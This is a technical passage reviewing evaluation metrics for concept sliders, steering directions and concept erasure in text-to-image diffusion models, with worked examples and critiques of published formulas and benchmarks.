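Ezra and colleagues propose two replacements. Conceptual range measures how far apart the two ends of the slider are. It is the average of a positive and a negative part:

CR_pos = a(x_max, c₊) − a(x_min, c₊)

CR_neg = a(x_min, c₋) − a(x_max, c₋)

CR = ½ (CR_pos + CR_neg)

where x_max and x_min are the images at the highest and lowest strengths. The published formula for CR_pos has a misprint. Both of its terms use the image at the minimum strength, so it would always equal zero. The version above follows the definition in the accompanying text and mirrors the formula for CR_neg.

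For example, if the score against the "old" prompt rises from 22 to 28 between the two ends and the score against the "young" prompt falls from 27 to 23, the range is ½ (6 + 4) = 5. Using both prompts has an advantage that is easier to see after rearranging the terms. If D(x) = a(x, c₊) − a(x, c₋), then

CR = ½ [D(x_max) − D(x_min)]

Conceptual range doesn't change when both scores rise equally. For example, a slider that zooms in on the face might make the image match "old person" and "young person" better by the same amount. This would raise ΔCLIP as if the person had aged, but leave conceptual range unchanged.

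Range also keeps the sign of the change. In the benchmark of Ezra and colleagues, Prompt Sliders, which learns a new word embedding for each concept, had a range of −4.70 for smiling and −2.75 for lipstick at the default strengths. The negative score for smiling means that the "smiling" end of the slider matched the smiling prompt less well, or the frowning prompt better, than the "frowning" end did. Averaging absolute changes could have made this look like a strong effect.

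However, range does not detect one-sided sliders, because its formula compares only the two ends and leaves out the unedited image. Suppose that one slider's scores against "old person" are 18 at the lowest strength, 24 with no edit and 24 at the highest strength, while another slider's are 21, 24 and 27. Both have a CR_pos of 6, but the first slider cannot make anybody older. Reporting a(x_max, c₊) − a(x₀, c₊) and a(x_min, c₋) − a(x₀, c₋) separately would show the difference and require no extra images.

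### Conceptual smoothness

Conceptual smoothness is meant to catch the jump. At each nonzero strength, Ezra and colleagues take the CLIP score against the positive prompt if the strength is positive and against the negative prompt if it is negative. They rescale the scores so that the highest attainable score is 1, put them in order on each side of zero, and compute the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbours:

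CSM = std(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ)

Lower is better, and 0 means that every step changes the score equally. The weakness is in the set of strengths, which leaves out zero. Applied to the two invented sliders (in points, before rescaling), the formula gives:

| | Gains at strengths 1, 2, 3 | Gaps without the unedited image | Smoothness | Gaps with the unedited image | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping slider | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 2.8 |
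| Gradual slider | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 2 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |

As printed, the formula gives both sliders a perfect score of 0, because it doesn't measure the gap between the unedited image and strength 1, where the jump happens. The new metric was supposed to handle exactly this case. If the unedited image is included, only the gradual slider scores 0.

But the published numbers must come from some other calculation. Prompt-to-Prompt left the images unchanged for the lipstick concept, with a range of 0.00 and an LPIPS of 0.00, yet its smoothness is listed as 0.30. If the images are identical, all the scores are equal and the gaps between them are 0, whether or not the unedited image is included. Released code could show what was computed, but in February 2026 the method's project page, *Free Sliders* by Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, had only example sliders and no link to code.

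However smoothness was calculated, it barely separates the five methods in the benchmark, whose averages for images all lie between 0.257 and 0.292. Prompt-to-Prompt, which often failed to change the image, has the best value. Ezra and colleagues write that a method that does nothing would have very poor smoothness, but the printed formula would give it a perfect score.

Including the unedited image would not fix two other defects. A slider that moves steadily in the wrong direction, with gains of −2, −4 and −6, still gets a perfect score of 0. The measure also penalises strong sliders, because multiplying all the gains by 3 triples the standard deviation even though the relative spacing of the steps is the same. A better version would first check that the slider moves in the right direction, then divide each gap by the total gain. The jumping slider makes 100%, 0% and 0% of its progress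 in its three steps, and the gradual slider makes a third in each. If the total gain is close to zero, smoothness is not meaningful and the evaluator should leave it blank.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) proposes another metric for how evenly a concept changes across edit strengths. It also uses an automatic search to space the strengths. The search generates images at a few strengths and measures the perceptual distance between neighbouring images. It then adds a new strength halfway across the widest gap and shifts the others until the gaps are similar. Because perceptual distance includes any visible change, a step that replaces the background and adds 5 years to a person's age could count the same as one that keeps the background and adds 20. Checking that the ages are evenly spaced requires a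 separate measure of age.

### What CLIP-type encoders miss

The encoder's faults affect all these measures. CLIP-type encoders are known to handle sentence structure poorly, because the score compares one vector for the whole image with one vector for the whole text.

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Winoground* (2022), using pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". One of their tests, like ΔCLIP, holds the caption fixed and compares the scores of two images. CLIP chose the correct image for both captions in only 10.5% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing and 88.5% for people.

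More recent work still finds this problem. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors each contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but the cosine between them does not capture it. Applying a linear transformation to the text vector before computing the cosine helped. The problem therefore comes partly from the cosine comparison, which ΔCLIP depends on.

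CLIP and similar models also have trouble with numbers and negation. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues retrained CLIP because the original was poor at matching captions to images with the right number of objects. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues found that such models often performed no better than chance when captions described something as absent.

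These limitations matter most when the prompt names two people and only one should age, or when the concept is a quantity, as in Ezra and colleagues' video slider for the number of hikers on a mountain. They have little effect on an age slider tested on portraits of one person, because only the words "old" and "young" distinguish the prompts. Negation can also cause errors. The negative prompt for Ezra and colleagues' cooked-food slider includes "not prepped in any way", and an encoder that largely ignores "not" may give prepared food a high score at the raw end. 'Raw vegetables' would avoid the negation.

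It is sensible to score images with a different encoder from the one inside the image generator. SDXL encodes its prompts with CLIP-type text encoders, the parts of the model that *Text Slider* adapts. If the generator and the metric both fail to distinguish two descriptions, an image may score well even though a person would reject it.

The scoring text can also introduce errors if it describes more than the named concept. The training prompts in *Text Slider* pair "full beard" with "masculine appearance" at the positive end of the beard slider, and "clean-shaven" with "youthful look" at the negative end. If an evaluator reused these prompts for scoring, making people look older and more masculine would raise the slider's score. The prompt "a person with a beard" is shorter and less likely to have this problem.

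### Measuring one attribute directly

When a concept is visible and well defined, measuring it directly is usually better than scoring how well the image matches a sentence. Gandikota and colleagues did this for an eye-size slider trained on pairs of images. They cropped each image to the detected face, then measured the area of the eyes using a face parser, a network that labels each pixel as eye, nose, skin and so on.

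| | Change in eye area | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 1.84 | 0.03 |
| Concept Slider | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.81 | 0.21 |

Custom Diffusion and Textual Inversion are customisation methods, which teach a model a new concept from example images. The paper calls the first column a ratio of change and lists 1.75 for the slider, while the text reports that the slider increased eye area 2.75 times. The two figures agree if the column gives the increase as a fraction of the original area, since 1 + 1.75 = 2.75. On that reading, the 0.81 listed for Textual Inversion means that it also made the eyes 81% larger. Someone who took the column as new area divided by old area would wrongly conclude that Textual Inversion made them 19% smaller.

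The slider reproduced about 95% of the change in its training pairs. This is much more informative than a ΔCLIP against "person with large eyes" would be, because a pixel count of the eyes has a physical meaning, and so does doubling it. But pixel counts need a correction for face size. If the eyes grow from 400 to 800 pixels while the face grows from 20,000 to 40,000 (invented numbers), the camera has moved closer and the eyes are the same size relative to the face. Surprise also widens the eyes, and sunglasses can make the parser fail. If the evaluator drops the failed images, the average covers only the faces the parser could handle, so the number of failures belongs beside the result.

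Attributes such as glasses, beards and smiles have no obvious area or length to measure, but a classifier trained on labelled photographs can detect them. Its mistakes tend to shrink the measured effect. If it recognises a share s of the images that have the attribute and correctly rejects a share q of those that don't, then

measured change = (s + q − 1) × true change

Suppose a slider raises the share of people with glasses from 10% to 70%, and the classifier has sensitivity s = 0.90 and specificity q = 0.95. The measured share will rise from 13.5% to 64.5%, or 51 points instead of 60. Dividing by s + q − 1 = 0.85 recovers the true figure, provided the error rates are the same for original and edited images. This assumption is doubtful at high edit strengths, where glasses may blend into the face in ways that were absent from the classifier's training data. The best check is to label a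 sample of edited images by hand at each strength.

A classifier may also rely on features that often accompany the attribute, such as grey hair for age. An age estimator that does this would overrate a slider that greys hair without adding wrinkles or sagging skin. Still, classifiers and estimators are better than CLIP for common attributes they can recognise reliably, and an age estimator gives results in years. CLIP is more useful for concepts that have no detector, such as "futuristic", and for a first pass over dozens of concepts.

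Yes/no questions, such as "Is the person wearing glasses?" or "Are there exactly three cups?", are the most flexible option. Human raters or a vision-language judge can answer them, though the judge's reliability needs its own test. They suit attributes that are either present or absent, and can also cover relations and counts, where CLIP is weakest. For a graded concept, a single question loses information, because a slider that ages someone from 30 to 55 may never change the answer to "Is this person old?" Asking whether the person looks older than 30, 40, 50 and 60 recovers some of that information.

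Gandikota and colleagues used this approach with human raters to test a slider meant to fix distorted hands. The raters marked whether the hands had faults in 150 SDXL images and in 150 images made with the slider from the same seeds and prompts. By majority vote, 62% of the original images had distorted hands, compared with 22% of the edited ones. Even if the two groups are treated as unpaired, the 95% interval for the 40-point difference is roughly 30 to 50 points.

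Because the images were seed-paired, the study could also have reported in how many images the slider repaired the hands and in how many it spoiled them. The totals correspond to 93 faulty images without the slider and 33 with it. The slider could have repaired 60 images and spoiled none, or repaired 80 and spoiled 20. For any yes/no attribute, counting the changes in each direction requires no extra labelling and distinguishes a reliable slider from an erratic one.

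Some concepts cannot be measured by asking a question about a single image. To test a "repair" slider, intended to make images more realistic, Gandikota and colleagues showed the original and edited images side by side to people, who chose the edited image about 80% of the time. But FID improved when the researchers ran the slider in reverse, towards more distortion, so an evaluator who relied on FID would have chosen the wrong sign for the slider.

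## Measuring unintended changes in the edited image

An age slider that reliably adds 30 years to a face may also blur the background, lighten the skin or add glasses. Papers on concept directions usually measure such side effects with one number per image pair, either LPIPS or CLIP image similarity, which is the cosine between CLIP's vectors for the original and the edited image. Both are quick to compute, but neither separates the intended change from the side effects.

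### Whole-image distance

LPIPS compares two images position by position and averages the result, so it depends on how much of the image changed as well as how strongly. Suppose a face fills 20% of an image (the numbers in this example are invented). Then, roughly,

LPIPS = 0.2 × (distance inside the face) + 0.8 × (distance outside it)

Slider A ages the face heavily (distance 0.40) and hardly changes the background (0.02). Slider B barely ages the face (0.12) but changes part of the background (0.09). Both have a whole-image LPIPS of 0.096, although A is clearly the better age slider.

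A low LPIPS doesn't guarantee specificity either. Changing a person's apparent ethnicity may take only a slightly different skin tone and a few altered contours. If this adds 0.05 to the distance inside the face, LPIPS for the whole image rises by only 0.01, and a slightly weaker age edit would offset that increase.

CLIP image similarity has the same faults, and its values are hard to interpret. In *MaSC*, Bartkowiak, Petersen and colleagues (2026) computed it for photographs of 50 objects in ten surroundings. Photographs of the same object in different surroundings had an average similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for photographs of different objects. A similarity of 0.75 after an edit is therefore weak evidence of whether the object is still the same one.

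Two whole-image scores can also disagree. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods for editing photographs of faces, using LPIPS and ArcFace, a face-recognition model that gives a high similarity when two pictures show the same person. On edits meant to make people look younger, Concept Sliders had the best ArcFace similarity (0.646) but the second-worst LPIPS (0.567). This could happen if most of the change fell outside the face, but neither score shows where the change fell.

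Part of the measured distance may come from reconstructing the image rather than editing it. To edit a real photograph, a diffusion model first has to recover a noisy latent that regenerates it, and the regenerated copy is never exact. In the pipeline of He and colleagues, LPIPS was already 0.169 with no edit, so the 0.243 they report for their own smile edit overstates the change the edit caused. Comparing images generated from the same seed, with and without the edit, avoids this problem.

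### Separating the object from its surroundings

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 cases that measures the edited object and its surroundings separately. It places each of 100 target concepts in ten contexts. The concepts are divided equally among colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance, and local state or geometry. For the target "rose in full bloom", five contexts don't specify the attribute, such as "a single rose in a garden with morning dew", and five contradict it, such as one describing a closed rose bud.

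For each case, a segmentation model outlines the object in the unedited image, and the intervention acts inside that outline at every denoising step. The benchmark then computes two numbers:

gain = cos(f(crop of x_η), g(q)) − cos(f(crop of x₀), g(q))

LPIPS-out = average LPIPS distance over all positions outside the object

Here q is the target text, and f and g are the image and text encoders of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP. The crop is a box around the object with a 15% margin on each side. For LPIPS-out, the researchers widen the outline by 12 pixels so that changes along the object's edge do not count as background changes.

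The directions come from SAEs. Xu and colleagues trained 150 of them on five layers of two one-step generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, and used the 30 from the middle layer for steering. Reconstruction accuracy was a poor guide to which SAEs would supply usable features. One SAE on an early Nitro layer explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations while using only 1.5% of its features. The SAEs that steered worst also had the fewest features to choose from.

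Each edit uses a single feature. Direct retrieval matches features to the full text "red dress" and can return a feature that responds to dresses of any colour. Contrastive retrieval first subtracts the text vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress", so the match depends more on the colour.

The researchers compared these features with a dense reference direction computed using the target image. They generated the target image from a prompt such as "a woman in a red dress", averaged the activations over the object in both the target and the original, and took the difference. They also tried generating directly from the new prompt. In the table, gains are multiplied by 1,000, and the single-feature rows are averages over the 15 SAEs tested on each model. The SANA teacher is a slower, multi-step model related to SANA-Sprint and uses the same SAEs.

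| | SANA-Sprint: gain | LPIPS-out | Nitro: gain | LPIPS-out | SANA teacher: gain | LPIPS-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 37.9 | 0.393 | 36.4 | 0.290 | 39.3 | 0.421 |
| Dense reference | 38.8 | 0.147 | 29.0 | 0.060 | 34.8 | 0.219 |
| One feature, direct | 21.8 | 0.161 | 17.9 | 0.058 | 19.8 | 0.222 |
| One feature, contrastive | 30.6 | 0.160 | 19.9 | 0.052 | 28.4 | 0.239 |

With contrastive retrieval, the best SAE on each model reached 86%, 78% and 86% of the dense reference's gain. This is impressive for one feature chosen without seeing the target image. But on SANA-Sprint, the best SAE caused more unintended change than the reference despite its smaller gain, with an LPIPS-out of 0.166 compared with 0.147.

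Contrastive retrieval raised the gain for all 15 SAEs on all three models, but its effect on the surroundings was mixed. LPIPS-out fell for 8 of the 15 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and 14 on Nitro, but rose for all 15 on the SANA teacher. Xu and colleagues conclude that better control of the target does not guarantee better preservation of the rest of the image.

That conclusion holds at the strengths they selected, but they chose each strength to maximise gain, without regard to changes outside the object. On the SANA teacher, contrastive retrieval had a 43% higher gain than direct retrieval with only 8% more outside change. If the evaluators lowered the strength of contrastive retrieval until the gains were equal, it might well preserve the surroundings better than direct retrieval. Testing this would require a curve of gain against LPIPS-out for each retrieval method.

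Choosing the strength by gain alone can increase unintended changes. In one of the paper's examples, raising the strength of a "red dress" feature from 0.15 to 0.30 (as a fraction of the typical activation length) nearly doubled LPIPS-out without increasing the gain. A more sensible rule would be to choose the lowest strength that reaches, say, 95% of the maximum gain.

The large LPIPS-out for a new prompt is some evidence that steering has an advantage over rewriting the prompt. On SANA-Sprint, the dense reference achieved a gain similar to the new prompt's with less than half the change outside the object. However, the reference acts only inside the object's outline, while a new prompt affects the whole image, so some of the advantage comes from the outline rather than the direction. The benchmark doesn't test a random direction inside the same outline, which would help separate the two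 effects. The same encoder also retrieved the single features, selected their strengths and scored the results, which makes their positive gains weaker evidence.

The surroundings changed even though the intervention did not directly alter them. Attention layers pass information between positions, so a change to the dress can also alter the wall behind it. An ordinary slider acts on the whole image and would probably change the surroundings more.

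A mask can also cause a change that the user wanted to be counted as unintended. Opening a closed umbrella has to change pixels outside its original outline, and a margin of 12 pixels in a 1,024-pixel image will not cover them. Turning a dress red should also turn its reflection in a mirror red, even if the reflection is outside the mask. For edits of shape, it is better to exclude from the measurement the area that the object covers in either the original or the edited image, although a direction that enlarges the object unnecessarily would then escape some of the penalty.

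### Masks and human judgement

There is some evidence that masks bring automatic scores closer to human judgement, though it comes from a related task. Bartkowiak and colleagues studied personalisation, in which a model has to place a specific object from a reference photograph in new scenes. Their masked similarity compares small patches instead of whole images:

similarity = (1/|F|) · Σ_{i in F} max_j cos(rᵢ, gⱼ)

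F is the set of patches that cover the object in the reference photograph, rᵢ is the vector for one of these patches, and gⱼ is the vector for any patch in the generated image. The score is the average similarity between each object patch and its best match in the generated image.

The researchers compared the scores with human ratings of how well the object had kept its identity, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Masked similarity reached 0.471, compared with 0.369 for whole-image similarity from the same SigLIP 2 encoder and 0.135 for CLIP image similarity. Human raters agreed with each other at 0.658. Rank correlations with the human ratings, which depend only on how the images are ordered, differed less, at 0.611 for masked similarity, 0.557 for whole-image similarity and 0.533 for CLIP. Part of the improvement from masking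 is therefore in the scale of the scores.

Masked similarity needs two changes before it can test sliders. It accepts a match anywhere in the image, so it would not detect that a person had moved from left to right. With seed-paired images, an evaluator can compare patches at the same position instead. Bartkowiak and colleagues also discard generated images in which the object covers less than 5% of the area, because the segmentation may have failed. In a slider test, the edit may have destroyed the object in those images, so they should count as failures.

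### A table of attribute changes

Masks cannot separate wanted from unwanted changes in the same region. For example, an age slider that also alters apparent ethnicity makes both changes in the face. The evaluator can instead run classifiers for many attributes on each image before and after the edit and report how every score changed.

Here is an invented example for an age slider on 200 seed-paired portraits. The scores are logits, the outputs of a classifier before it converts them to probabilities. The last column shows the results for a random direction of the same size.

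| Attribute | Mean change | Mean absolute change | Mean absolute change, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (target) | +3.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Grey hair | +1.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Male | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Pale skin | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Glasses | +0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Smiling | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Glasses and smiling changed no more than they did under the random direction. The slider tends to lighten people's skin. It also makes some faces more masculine and others more feminine, but these changes cancel out in the average, so they show up only in the column of absolute changes. Grey hair is arguably part of looking old, so the evaluator should decide before the test whether to count it as a side effect.

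He and colleagues reduce such a table to one number, the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR). For each attribute a, they compute the mean absolute change in its logit over N image pairs:

Δₐ = (1/N) · Σᵢ |fₐ(x′ᵢ) − fₐ(xᵢ)|

EPR = Δ_target / (Δ_other + ε)

Here x and x′ are the original and edited images, Δ_other is the average of Δₐ over the other attributes, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, Δ_other is (1.6 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3)/5 = 0.7 and the EPR is 3.0/0.7 ≈ 4.3.

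The ratio depends heavily on which attributes are in the list. Leaving out grey hair raises the EPR to 6.3. Keeping grey hair and adding 34 irrelevant attributes that each change by 0.1 raises it to 17 for the same images. Averaging also hides a single large side effect. A slider that moved the "male" score by 3.5 and left the other four attributes alone would also have an EPR of 4.3. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a slider that made everyone look younger by 3.0 would have the same EPR.

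### The published Editing Precision Ratios

Using this ratio, He and colleagues tested a method that trains an SAE on the activations of a face-generating model, learns which features are associated with a named attribute, and shifts the strongest one. They compared it with five other editing methods on 32 photographs per attribute. Their classifiers were based on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labels per image, and they counted a change in any label except the target as a side effect.

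In the main results, the paper's method had the highest EPR for all five attributes: 4.47 for smiling, 2.16 for beards, 1.82 for looking young, 1.39 for blond hair and 1.06 for a big nose. Some of these leads are too small to matter. For a big nose, Concept Sliders scored 1.04, and the paper reports spreads of ±0.61 and ±0.78 around the two scores.

Concept Sliders may also have been run at unsuitable strengths. The researchers list strengths of 1, 32, 64, 96 and 128, whereas *Text Slider* tested Concept Sliders only up to 4. A slider at very high strength would probably damage other attributes.

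Comparing the five attributes with each other is not meaningful either. CelebA has separate labels for goatees, moustaches, sideburns and stubble, so even a perfect beard edit will probably change several "other" attributes. A nose edit has no such set of related labels, though it has other problems, including a weak classifier.

A larger concern is the choice of classifier. The main results use one called ResNet18. In their supplement, He and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three others, and for smiling the ranking changed:

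| Classifier | CASL | SwiftEdit | Asyrp | Concept Sliders | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4.47 | 3.36 | 3.20 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.24 | 4.52 | 3.49 | 1.33 | 0.85 |
| VGG16 | 3.63 | 4.68 | 3.74 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.37 | 2.43 | 2.37 | 1.64 | 1.14 |

SwiftEdit, a fast text-guided editor, had the highest score with three of the four classifiers. For the big-nose attribute, VGG16 gave the unedited reconstructions an EPR of 0.91, higher than for any of the six methods. The researchers advise treating EPR as a relative measure within one classifier. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which method is better when the highest-scoring method depends on the classifier.

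The ratio is also a poor measure of how large a side effect is. When He and colleagues increased the strength of their smile edit, the changes in smiling and in the other attributes grew together, so EPR stayed nearly constant. They see this as a sign of a clean direction, and it may be, but a user still gets larger side effects from the stronger edit. When He and colleagues shifted several features at once, EPR fell as the strength increased.

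Publishing the whole table is therefore better, with EPR as an optional summary. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of the corresponding classifier's scores on unedited images would make the rows more comparable. The analysis should also account for chance findings, because with 39 attributes and a 5% significance level, about two will look significant even if nothing changed.

### When the classifier is the problem

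A weak classifier makes side effects look smaller than they are. On CelebA's test photographs, ResNet18 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on images with and without the attribute) of 98% for "male" but only 63% for "big lips". The correction factor for classifier errors, s + q − 1, is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, or about 0.25 for big lips. A slider that gave big lips to an extra 20% of people would therefore appear to give them to only about 5%. A weak classifier also makes changes in logits look smaller, though not by exactly this factor. In EPR, poor classifiers for the other attributes can make a method look more precise.

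Some side effects have no classifier. CelebA has no label for ethnicity, and the classifier for its nearest label, "pale skin", had a balanced accuracy of 75%. An age slider could therefore have the racial side effect that Gandikota and colleagues found and still have an excellent EPR.

Correlations in training data cause a different kind of error. Suppose a beard slider raises a classifier's "male" score. The slider may also have changed the jaw and brow, if the image generator learned from pictures in which beards and masculine features usually appear together. But the classifier learned from similar pictures, so the added beard alone may have raised the score.

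One way to tell these explanations apart is to cover the beard area in both images and run the classifier again. If the edited image still gets a higher "male" score, something outside the beard has changed. Another way is to score photographs of the same men with and without beards. If a beard alone adds 0.9 to the score and the slider adds 1.2 (invented numbers), other changes account for about 0.3. Neither check is perfect, since a classifier may, for example, behave oddly on a half-covered face, but both are better than relying on the original score alone.

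The target attribute has the same problem: an age classifier that relies on grey hair inflates the top of the ratio.

### Holding attributes fixed during training

Developers can also try to prevent side effects when they build the slider. Gandikota and colleagues did this by listing attributes to hold fixed and using one prompt pair for each. This can prevent some side effects but not all.

Suppose 80% of the people a model generates for "old person" have light skin, compared with 50% for "young person". The difference between the noise predictions for the two prompts then contains roughly one unit of age and 0.3 units of light skin. If both prompts name the same ethnicity, the skin component should cancel, provided the model follows them.

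Now suppose that 40% of old people and 15% of young people wear glasses in every ethnic group. Each pair still contains 0.25 units of glasses. Summing four pairs gives four units of age and one unit of glasses, the same proportion as before, so adding more ethnicities will never remove the glasses. It also lengthens the summed direction, so comparing sliders with different numbers of pairs requires dividing each sum by its number of pairs or matching the sliders' target effects.

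Attributes on the list can also interfere with each other. If "Asian" and "male" are separate entries, the pair "male old person" and "male young person" holds gender constant but can still introduce a difference in ethnicity. Holding both constant requires a pair for each combination of ethnicity and gender. Five ethnicities and two genders make 10 pairs, and adding people with and without glasses makes 20. Every pair needs two noise predictions at each training step, so a developer soon has to choose what to leave out.

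Race or gender changed in 10% of the age slider's images even with the list in use, so attributes on the list still need testing. Some of those changes might be labelling errors, where two nearly identical faces were given different labels. Counting these changes in images edited with a random direction would show how many.

Attributes outside the list need testing even more, because the training objective does not protect them. If a slider fails a test on an attribute and the developer then adds that attribute to the list, testing that attribute is no longer an independent check, and the next version needs a test on a new one. Evaluators can easily find candidates by looking through the image pairs with the largest LPIPS. They should also look through a random sample of the other pairs, because a change in apparent ethnicity may barely raise LPIPS.

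## Measuring damage to other concepts and prompts

A direction can also change images that have nothing to do with its label. A LoRA slider alters weights that the model uses for every prompt, and a steering vector acts on whatever activations pass through its layer. If a user leaves an age slider on and asks for a wolf or a bowl of fruit, the image may differ from the one the unmodified model would have generated. The evaluator needs images of other concepts to detect this, because checking a portrait for side effects won't reveal it.

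The most developed tests come from research on concept erasure, which tries to stop a model from generating something, such as a cartoon character or an artist's style, while leaving everything else intact. Many erasure methods train the model to treat the unwanted prompt as if it were another one, often an empty prompt:

ε̂_new(xₜ, c_erased, t) ≈ ε̂_old(xₜ, c_replacement, t)

Other concepts depend on the same weights, so this training can damage them too.

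These erasure tests can be adapted for sliders and steering, but their results don't show how much damage to expect there, because erasure is a stronger edit. It has to suppress a concept completely and is usually permanent. Sliders need testing at several positive and negative strengths. They also need a stricter standard, because erasure tests mostly check whether a wolf is still recognisable as a wolf, and an age slider that gave every wolf a grey muzzle would pass. Most of the published numbers also come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, so they are a poor guide to damage in current models.

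### The basic design

The evaluator chooses control concepts, which the edit should not affect, and generates images of them with the original and modified models from the same prompts and seeds. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) used 13 concepts: ten objects, such as "garbage truck" and "golf ball", and three art styles. Each concept was erased in turn, with the other 12 as controls and 10 images per control. This gives 120 control images for each modified model and 13 × 120 = 1,560 for each erasure method.

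An image classifier recognised the control objects in 75.0% of images after Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which computes new cross-attention weights with a formula. It recognised them in 52.2% after gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training objective on images of the unwanted concept. The control results don't include the unmodified model, but elsewhere in the paper that model scored 78.0% on images of the same concepts. Compared with that baseline, UCE lowered recognition by about 3 percentage points and gradient ascent by about 26.

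Ten images per control are enough to estimate an overall average but not to identify which control the edit damaged. If the true accuracy is 90% both before and after the edit, the difference between two unpaired sets of 10 images has a 95% interval of about ±26 points. With 500 images in each set, it is about ±4 points.

### Reading CLIP scores and FID

The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its own prompt, so a low score is desirable for the erased concept but not for the controls. After Snoopy is erased, an image generated from "Snoopy" should no longer match that word, but an image generated from the control prompt "Mickey" should match "Mickey" as well as it did before. Averaging the two scores would hide whether a drop came from erasing Snoopy or from damaging Mickey.

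The CLIP score never falls to zero. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) reduced the score for Snoopy from 28.51 to 19.42 with their erasure method, CARE. If roughly 9 points separate a clear Snoopy from no Snoopy, a 1-point loss on a control is about a ninth of that range, which is more serious than it sounds. In the study by Lu and colleagues, UCE and gradient ascent differed by only 2.4 CLIP points on the controls, but by 23 points in recognition accuracy. A ruined image can also produce a low score on the erased concept, so evaluators should look at the images as well.

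Using FID to compare the modified model's images with real photographs measures general quality, but it can miss a lot of damage. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested a method called AP by erasing five objects at once and checking five others that should have survived. On everyday captions, FID rose only from 16.1 to 16.3 and the CLIP score fell only from 26.4 to 26.1, but recognition accuracy for the other five objects fell from 78.0% to 55.2%.

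Comparing the modified model's images with the original model's images of the same control measures change instead. If the images are seed-paired and nothing has changed, this FID is zero. Upman and colleagues report both FID and CLIP score for images of Tom Cruise after erasing Bruce Lee:

| Erasure method | CLIP score | FID from original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.12 | – |
| Concept Ablation | 30.97 | 53.53 |
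| SPM | 31.13 | 28.54 |
| AdaVD | 31.10 | 13.11 |
| CARE | 31.13 | 5.89 |

The methods have almost the same CLIP scores, but their FIDs differ by a factor of nine. All of them probably still produce a recognisable Tom Cruise, but some produce quite different pictures of him. FID doesn't show whether those pictures are worse. For a slider, however, a different picture is itself a side effect, because the user expected the slider not to affect that prompt.

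### Damage to neighbouring concepts

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., August 2025) presents a benchmark with 79 everyday objects. Each prompt either leaves the object's size open or gives one of three sizes, and does the same for colour and material. This makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. At four images per prompt, each model must generate 20,224 images.

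The benchmark divides prompts into those the edit should affect and those it shouldn't. If the edit erases "car", a red car should disappear too, but a bus should not. Sliders need the same division. An age slider for people should also affect doctors, so "doctor" prompts test the target effect and can't serve as controls.

Saha and colleagues tested six erasure methods. With CLIP as the classifier, accuracy on prompts that erasure should not have affected fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. Three vision-language models gave similar results. The damage was greater for prompts closer to the target, whether closeness was measured by the cosine between text vectors or by the number of attributes that differed. For example, after erasing "blue couch", none of the methods could still produce a blue chair.

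The benchmark also measures attribute leakage, in which an attribute ends up on the wrong object. One example erases "couch" and then prompts the model for a blue couch and a potted plant. The original model gave the attribute to the other object in about 35% of images, and the modified models did so in 52% to 61%. Some of this increase may come from the missing object rather than from damage to the model's handling of attributes, since the plant is the main thing left to be blue once the couch is gone. Running the original model on the same prompt with the word "couch" deleted would show how much leakage to expect from the missing object alone.

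Prompts with two objects are also useful for sliders. An evaluator could apply an age slider to "a man and a dog" and check whether the dog gets older too.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* by Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduced EraseBench, which covers more than 100 concepts and groups the controls by their relation to the target. The controls include similar objects (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), related members of a category (goldfish and guppy) and things often mentioned together (lock and key). Each concept has more than 10 prompts, with 10 images per prompt. The table gives recognition accuracy on the controls, in per cent, for three of the five methods tested.

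| Relation to the erased concept | Original | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | 85.0 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Similar artists | 69.0 | 49.2 | 27.4 | 22.8 |
| Same category | 92.1 | 66.9 | 60.1 | 36.7 |
| Often paired | 88.5 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 57.5 |

The three methods show about the same damage on similar objects, but Receler does far more damage than MACE on artists and members of the same category. An evaluation with only one kind of neighbour could easily miss this difference.

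UCE preserved similar objects best, at 82.7%, but left the erased concepts recognisable in 41.8% of images. As with sliders, methods can be compared fairly only if they suppress the target about equally. Receler and MACE did so when erasing "cat", reducing recognition of cats to 5% and 7%, but tigers were still recognisable in 27% of images with Receler and 86% with MACE.

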